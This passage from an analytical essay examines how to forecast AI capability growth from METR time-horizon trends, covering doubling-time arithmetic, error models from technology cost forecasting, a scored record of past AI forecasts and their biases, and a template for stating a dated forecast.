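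We also can't tell whether the gap is widening from its size on a single date. Suppose AI was equally good at two kinds of work at the start of 2024, and its horizon then began doubling every 3.6 months on work that programs can check but kept doubling every seven months on other work. By November 2026 the gap would be 24-fold, about as large as the gap between METR's result and OpenAI's at 80%. A gap that had been 24-fold since before 2024 would look the same today.

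A company could test whether progress on real work matches METR's trend or is slower by giving each new model the same sample of past requests and having people check the results. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026. If real work keeps pace with METR's trend and GPT-5's slope applies, new models should complete about 78% of the same tasks a year later. If the horizon for real work takes twice as long to double, they should complete about 58%.

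## Stating a dated forecast and learning from past ones

Once a forecaster has settled on a measure, a rate and a curve, getting a date is simple arithmetic. On a straight trend line,

date = release date + T · log2(target/h0)

where h0 is the latest measured horizon, T is the doubling time, and the release date is that of the model that scored h0. Starting from 27 hours, the calculation gives:

| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
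|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours), 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Working month, 80% success | 5.1 | 18 months | 36 months |

The last row starts from an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, which is what a 27-hour model would have with GPT-5's slope.

Forecasters can easily set a date too late by counting from the day a result was published instead of the day the model came out. Kinniment and colleagues published the 27-hour figure on 20 November 2026, but the models they tested came out earlier. Faisal names GPT-6 Astra among them, and people were already using Astra in September. If the 27-hour model came out in mid-September, the faster rate reaches a working month around the start of July 2027. Counting from the day of publication gives early September. Forecasts of what METR will have reported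 by some date have a similar problem, because METR takes at least one or two weeks to test a model, often longer, and skips some models altogether.

### Errors in the starting point and in the rate

If the true starting horizon is half the measured one, every date in the table falls one doubling time later, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more the further ahead the target is. If horizons double every 4.6 months instead of 3.6, the working month arrives 2.6 months later than forecast and the working year 6.2 months later.

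In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which moves the forecast date for a one-working-year horizon by about two months at most. An error in the starting point therefore matters more than an error in the doubling time for any target less than 12 doublings away. But the reanalysis kept METR's tasks and didn't address which period's rate will continue. Using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 delays the forecast date for a one-working-month horizon by 9 months and for a one-working-year horizon by 21.

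It is also unclear what the longer targets mean, because, as Cotra points out, long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Splitting up the work of fixing one failing test doesn't help, but a team can divide a month-long project and always divides one that takes several years of work. If longer projects were always easier to divide, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some of them managing the others. A 50% horizon of 80 hours is only 1.6 doublings from 27 hours, or about six months at the faster rate, but doing tasks reliably requires a success rate above 50%.

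Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Splitting a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task, and a two-month horizon is 13 months away at the same rate. Either way, AI might complete some year-long projects well before the date the formula gives for a 2,000-hour horizon.

### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts usually are and tested the answer on many technologies. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

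y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n

Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n of typical size K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year progress continues from the worse level. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from the latest value.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The τ shocks still to come add K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated rate is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies this by τ². Together,

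variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

When the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m steps, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ = m. Shocks contribute more to the expected squared error when the forecast horizon is shorter than the period the data cover, and the error in the estimated rate contributes more at longer horizons.

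Farmer and Lafond started with the yearly costs of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, dozens of chemicals, milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they pretended to be in some past year, used only the six years of data up to then, and forecast the cost in every later year for up to two decades. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

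The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks cancelled out less than independent shocks would. The formula matched the errors at almost every distance once it included one extra number to allow for this, the same for every technology. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though fewer technologies had records long enough to check. Using more past data improved the forecasts, up to the 16 years that the main tests covered.

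*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on how many units manufacturers had made so far, which is closer to the cause of progress. It found that using production was only slightly better. When one method forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

### Does the formula fit AI?

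We can try it on METR's data. The longest horizon among the public models in METR's results was 60 minutes at the end of February 2025, 121 at the end of May, 214 at the end of August, 320 at the end of November and 719 at the end of February 2026. The four quarterly steps average 0.90 doublings and vary by about 0.25 doublings (the estimate of K). Extending the average for three more quarters gives 77 hours for November 2026, with a 95% range of about 21 to 280 hours. METR's 27 hours is near the bottom of that range.

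That is a decent result for a method that uses five numbers, although the range is so wide that the outcome was likely to fall inside it. The method also depends on assumptions that suit AI less well than they suit solar panels.

The formula assumes that every surprise is permanent. But part of the movement in METR's chart is measurement error, which doesn't carry over to the next model. If Opus 4.6 measured too high by luck, a forecast that starts from it starts too high, and a line fitted to several models would be a better starting point. Starting from Opus 4.6 would be better if it was a real jump. With one measurement per model, nobody can fully separate a real jump from measurement error.

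Farmer and Lafond measured progress in dollars per unit, whereas METR measures it in hours, using a set of tasks that changes. Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, so time horizons could start growing faster or slower when they enter a new range, even if the models improve steadily.

Time horizons are also growing far faster than any technology in the test improved. They are growing about tenfold a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, fell by a factor of 2.3 a year. Faster technologies were also noisier. Extrapolating that relationship to AI would give a typical yearly shock of about sixfold in either direction, compared with the 1.4-fold implied by the four quarters above. AI progress may be unusually smooth, or four quarters may be too few to have included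 a bad one.

Selection affects the test too, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record, including the years they then forecast, to decide whether it was improving. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which costs would keep falling. The same caution applies to METR's chart, which became famous because it went up.

The formula's most serious problem is that it assumes a constant rate. The errors measured in the cost data include breaks in trend, but METR's doubling time fell by about half around 2024, and Epoch AI found a speed-up on two other measures. Suppose a quarterly shock is typically 0.36 doublings, which allows for the doubled squared errors that Farmer and Lafond found, and the rate is estimated from seven quarters of data. The typical error in the forecast date is then about 3 months for the working month and 5 months for the working year. The old doubling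 time of seven months puts those dates 9 and 21 months later. Under the formula, a return to the old pace would be nearly impossible, although that pace lasted for about five years. A forecaster has to separately add the uncertainty about which rate applies.

### A record of past forecasts

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a forecasting contest with prizes of $5,000 for each of four benchmarks. The best model at the time solved 7% of the problems in one of them, a set of competition math problems called MATH. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt was astonished that they predicted so much progress. A Google model reached 50.3% in the summer of 2022.

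Steinhardt then published forecasts for June 2023 on MATH and on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects. Each forecast was a full probability distribution, which made it easy to score. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of its forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th.

The later forecasts mostly concern time horizons. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend of a doubling every seven months and expected AI to do month-long software tasks within five years. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a range of 2027 to 2031 for this. In September 2025, Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year. Late in 2025,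 a METR employee asked about a dozen colleagues what the longest time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The following January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a forecast for the same date.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* checks a forecast of a different kind of time horizon, measured when a model must answer immediately without writing out its reasoning. The forecasters had extrapolated a trend from models released up to April 2026.

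| Made | Method | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021, contest | Judgement of paid forecasters | 52% on MATH by 2025 | Far too slow: 50.3% in mid-2022 |
| July 2022, Steinhardt | Judgement, as a distribution | MATH and MMLU in June 2023 | Good: 41st and 66th percentiles |
| March 2025, Kwa and colleagues | Straight line since 2019 | One-month horizon by about 2030 | Open, probably too slow |
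| September 2025, Schrittwieser | Extending METR's trend | Eight hours by mid-2026 | Right: about 12 hours in February |
| September 2025, Schrittwieser | Extending scores on expert work | Matches experts in many industries by end of 2026 | Open, depends on the test |
| Late 2025, METR staff | Poll | 68% chance of over 16 hours by end of 2026, 29% of over 32 | Open: 27 hours so far |
| January 2026, Cotra | Long-run line, adjusted upwards | 24 hours by end of 2026 (15 to 40) | Open: 27 hours so far |
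| January 2026, Cotra | Recent rate | ECI score of 169 by end of 2026 | Too slow: 174 in November |
| March 2026, Cotra | Latest model and other evidence | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | Open, looks too fast |
| 2026, horizon without written reasoning | Line since 2019 | 7 minutes by 2028, 30 minutes by 2030 | Too slow: probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |

Some of the open rows are already informative. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, they would have reached about 7.5 hours by November 2026. Actual horizons were 1.8 doublings ahead of that. For the one-month horizon to arrive as late as 2030, the doubling time would now have to lengthen to about 14 months.

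Cotra's January forecast looks very good as worded, but it may still have underestimated the models. Its median was 24 hours and its 80th percentile was 40, so a result of 27 hours is at roughly the 58th percentile. But Cotra was forecasting the result on whatever tasks METR would be using, knew that METR would need new ones, and did not adjust for the change. If the new suite halves horizons, 27 hours corresponds to 54 on the old one, well above the forecast's 80th percentile.

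The staff poll has the same uncertainty. Its answers imply a median of about 22 hours, which one reader at the time called way above trend. The respondents also gave only around a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable figure at all.

Schrittwieser's first prediction shows why forecasts need careful wording. If it refers to METR's 50% horizon, it came true several months early, even if the lowest reanalyses of Opus 4.6 fall short of eight hours. But it could also mean that a model can work unattended for a day, which METR's chart can't settle because its hours measure how long tasks take humans.

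The second prediction could get opposite scores at the end of the year, depending on the test. On GDPval, which compares models with human experts, a fitted curve had already reached 87% in March 2026. But Hong gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Neither test is unreasonable, so Schrittwieser would have needed to name one in advance.

### Extending a line wrongly, and refusing to extend it

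A forecast can turn out too slow for two reasons. The forecaster may have extended the past trend correctly, but the trend then sped up. Or the trend may have continued when the forecaster expected it to stop. We can tell which happened by fitting a straight line to the data available on the day of the forecast, extending it, and comparing its error with the forecaster's.

The forecast for horizons without written reasoning and the one-month forecast both failed because they extended the past trend, and models then improved faster. Cotra's ECI forecast was a similar failure. The top score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending that trend would also have given about 169. The forecast was 5 points too low, which is about one doubling of the time horizon, though part of the gap could come from Epoch AI's refitting of the scores.

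Ge and colleagues failed to extrapolate the trend when they fitted an S-curve in February 2026. By November, the curve had fallen further behind actual progress than the long-run line they had argued against. The slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons* will be another such failure if growth hasn't slowed by the end of 2027. Outside AI, Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

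The 2021 contest is harder to classify because MATH was new and had no trend to extend. A reader commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* suggested that the forecasters could instead have looked at how quickly scores rose on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what later happened on MATH. The reader already knew the MATH result and picked an example that fit it very well. Still, anyone facing a new benchmark could collect such cases beforehand.

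Forecasters have also gone wrong by expecting too much. In 2025 ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning could bring very fast progress, perhaps including an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings shorter. Extending the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the horizon doubling every seven months, would have given 1 hour 40 minutes, which is much closer. The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* was also above the measured horizons.

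Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high for nearly every benchmark but too low for AI companies' revenue. December's revenue, multiplied by 12, was about $30 billion, while Cotra had forecast about $17 billion. The January 2026 forecasts stayed close to the trend, and their median time horizon is within 0.2 doublings of METR's latest figure. Cotra's March guess of over 100 hours, made after Opus 4.6, is at least 1.9 doublings above that figure, or 0.9 if the new suite halves horizons. A single surprising model was a good reason to widen the range upwards, but a weaker reason to raise the median fourfold, given how uncertain that model's own horizon was.

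The seven-month line fell 1.8 doublings behind over 21 months, while the fast case for 2025 overshot by the same amount within about half a year. This somewhat supports starting from the line and moving away from it only modestly, as Cotra did in January.

### Which forecasts get counted

The ten rows in the table aren't a fair sample of AI forecasts. Nearly all come from people who follow the field closely and were willing to publish a number. People who think AI is overrated usually don't predict a specific figure, such as the time horizon in December, so there is nothing to score.

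*Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) recalls three forecasts from 2025: Elon Musk predicted that chatbots would become smarter than humans that year, Sam Altman that fully autonomous AIs would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of all software code by the end of the year. According to the article, none had come true by mid-January 2026. Because bold forecasts by famous people attract attention, adding these three to the table would make forecasters look too optimistic, but leaving them out makes the record look better than it was. As quoted in the article, they aren't extensions of a measured trend, so they are weak evidence about whether trend lines work.

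Successful forecasts also get more attention. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* is an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about an earlier scenario that covers its misses as well as its hits. That is fair to one forecaster, but a magazine is more likely to revisit an old scenario if its author has since become well known, and a good record is one way that happens. Most scenarios from the same period that went badly wrong have no such interview.

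The rows aren't independent either. Five of the ten concern METR's horizon, and all five depend on the same few models and on two or three versions of a task suite. When horizons began growing faster in 2024, every forecast based on the older rate became too slow at the same time. Counting them as separate failures would exaggerate how often extrapolated trends turn out too low.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline adds another bias, because a prediction that something will happen by December can come true in August but can't fail that early. Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), dated mid-August, reviews ten forecasts about tasks such as planning a child's birthday party or making a short film. Cotra had given five easier tasks an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year and five harder ones a 20% chance. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, winning a Pokémon game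 and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, and had probably done a third easier task. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect five of the ten by December, so three or four in August fits quite well. Cotra had the impression that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, but warned that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

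Frequent revision makes forecasts harder to score. The *AI 2027* team had moved its dates later, and then in November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them earlier. Forecasters should revise when evidence arrives, but if they do so often, some version will have been close whatever happens. A fair score counts every version, weighted by how long it stood.

Steinhardt's contest avoided most of these problems because the questions and deadlines were fixed before anyone answered, and Steinhardt reported all four results. On one question, about how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures, progress was slower than the forecasters expected. A list of memorable forecasts would probably have left that result out. Farmer and Lafond went further by making every forecast their data allowed, so they couldn't pick convenient starting years.

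### A short form for a forecast

Most of the arguments over the rows above are about things the forecaster left unstated. A usable forecast needs only a few lines. This example uses the faster rate and assumes that the 27-hour model came out in mid-September 2026:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Longest time horizon of any public model on METR's task suite of November 2026 |
| Success rate | 50% |
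| Period behind the rate | Frontier models since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months |
| Curve | Straight line on a logarithmic axis, from 27 hours |
| Date and range | 167 hours in July 2027, with an 80% chance of between February 2027 and March 2028 |
| What would overturn it | A longest horizon below 90 hours, or above 1,000, at the end of September 2027 |

The early end of the range corresponds to a true starting horizon of 54 hours and a doubling time of three months, and the late end to a return to a seven-month doubling time. The 80% is a judgement, since no formula gives the probability that the rate changes.

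The last row takes some thought, because an observation can overturn a forecast only if the rival forecast gives a clearly different value for the same date. After t months, lines with doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months are t/3.6 − t/7 doublings apart. That is less than one doubling after six months, and a single measured horizon can easily be wrong by that much, so a disappointing or impressive model in the spring of 2027 would be a poor reason to drop the forecast. By the end of September 2027, the gap would be 1.7 doublings, with the faster line at about 300 hours and the slower one at about 90.

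The forecast should also state what happens if METR changes its tasks again or can no longer measure horizons that long. The simplest rule is to compare models only on the suite named in the first row, and to void the forecast if METR stops using that suite. In March, Cotra doubted that METR could make tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of 2026, and measuring a 167-hour horizon would take tasks several times longer than those.
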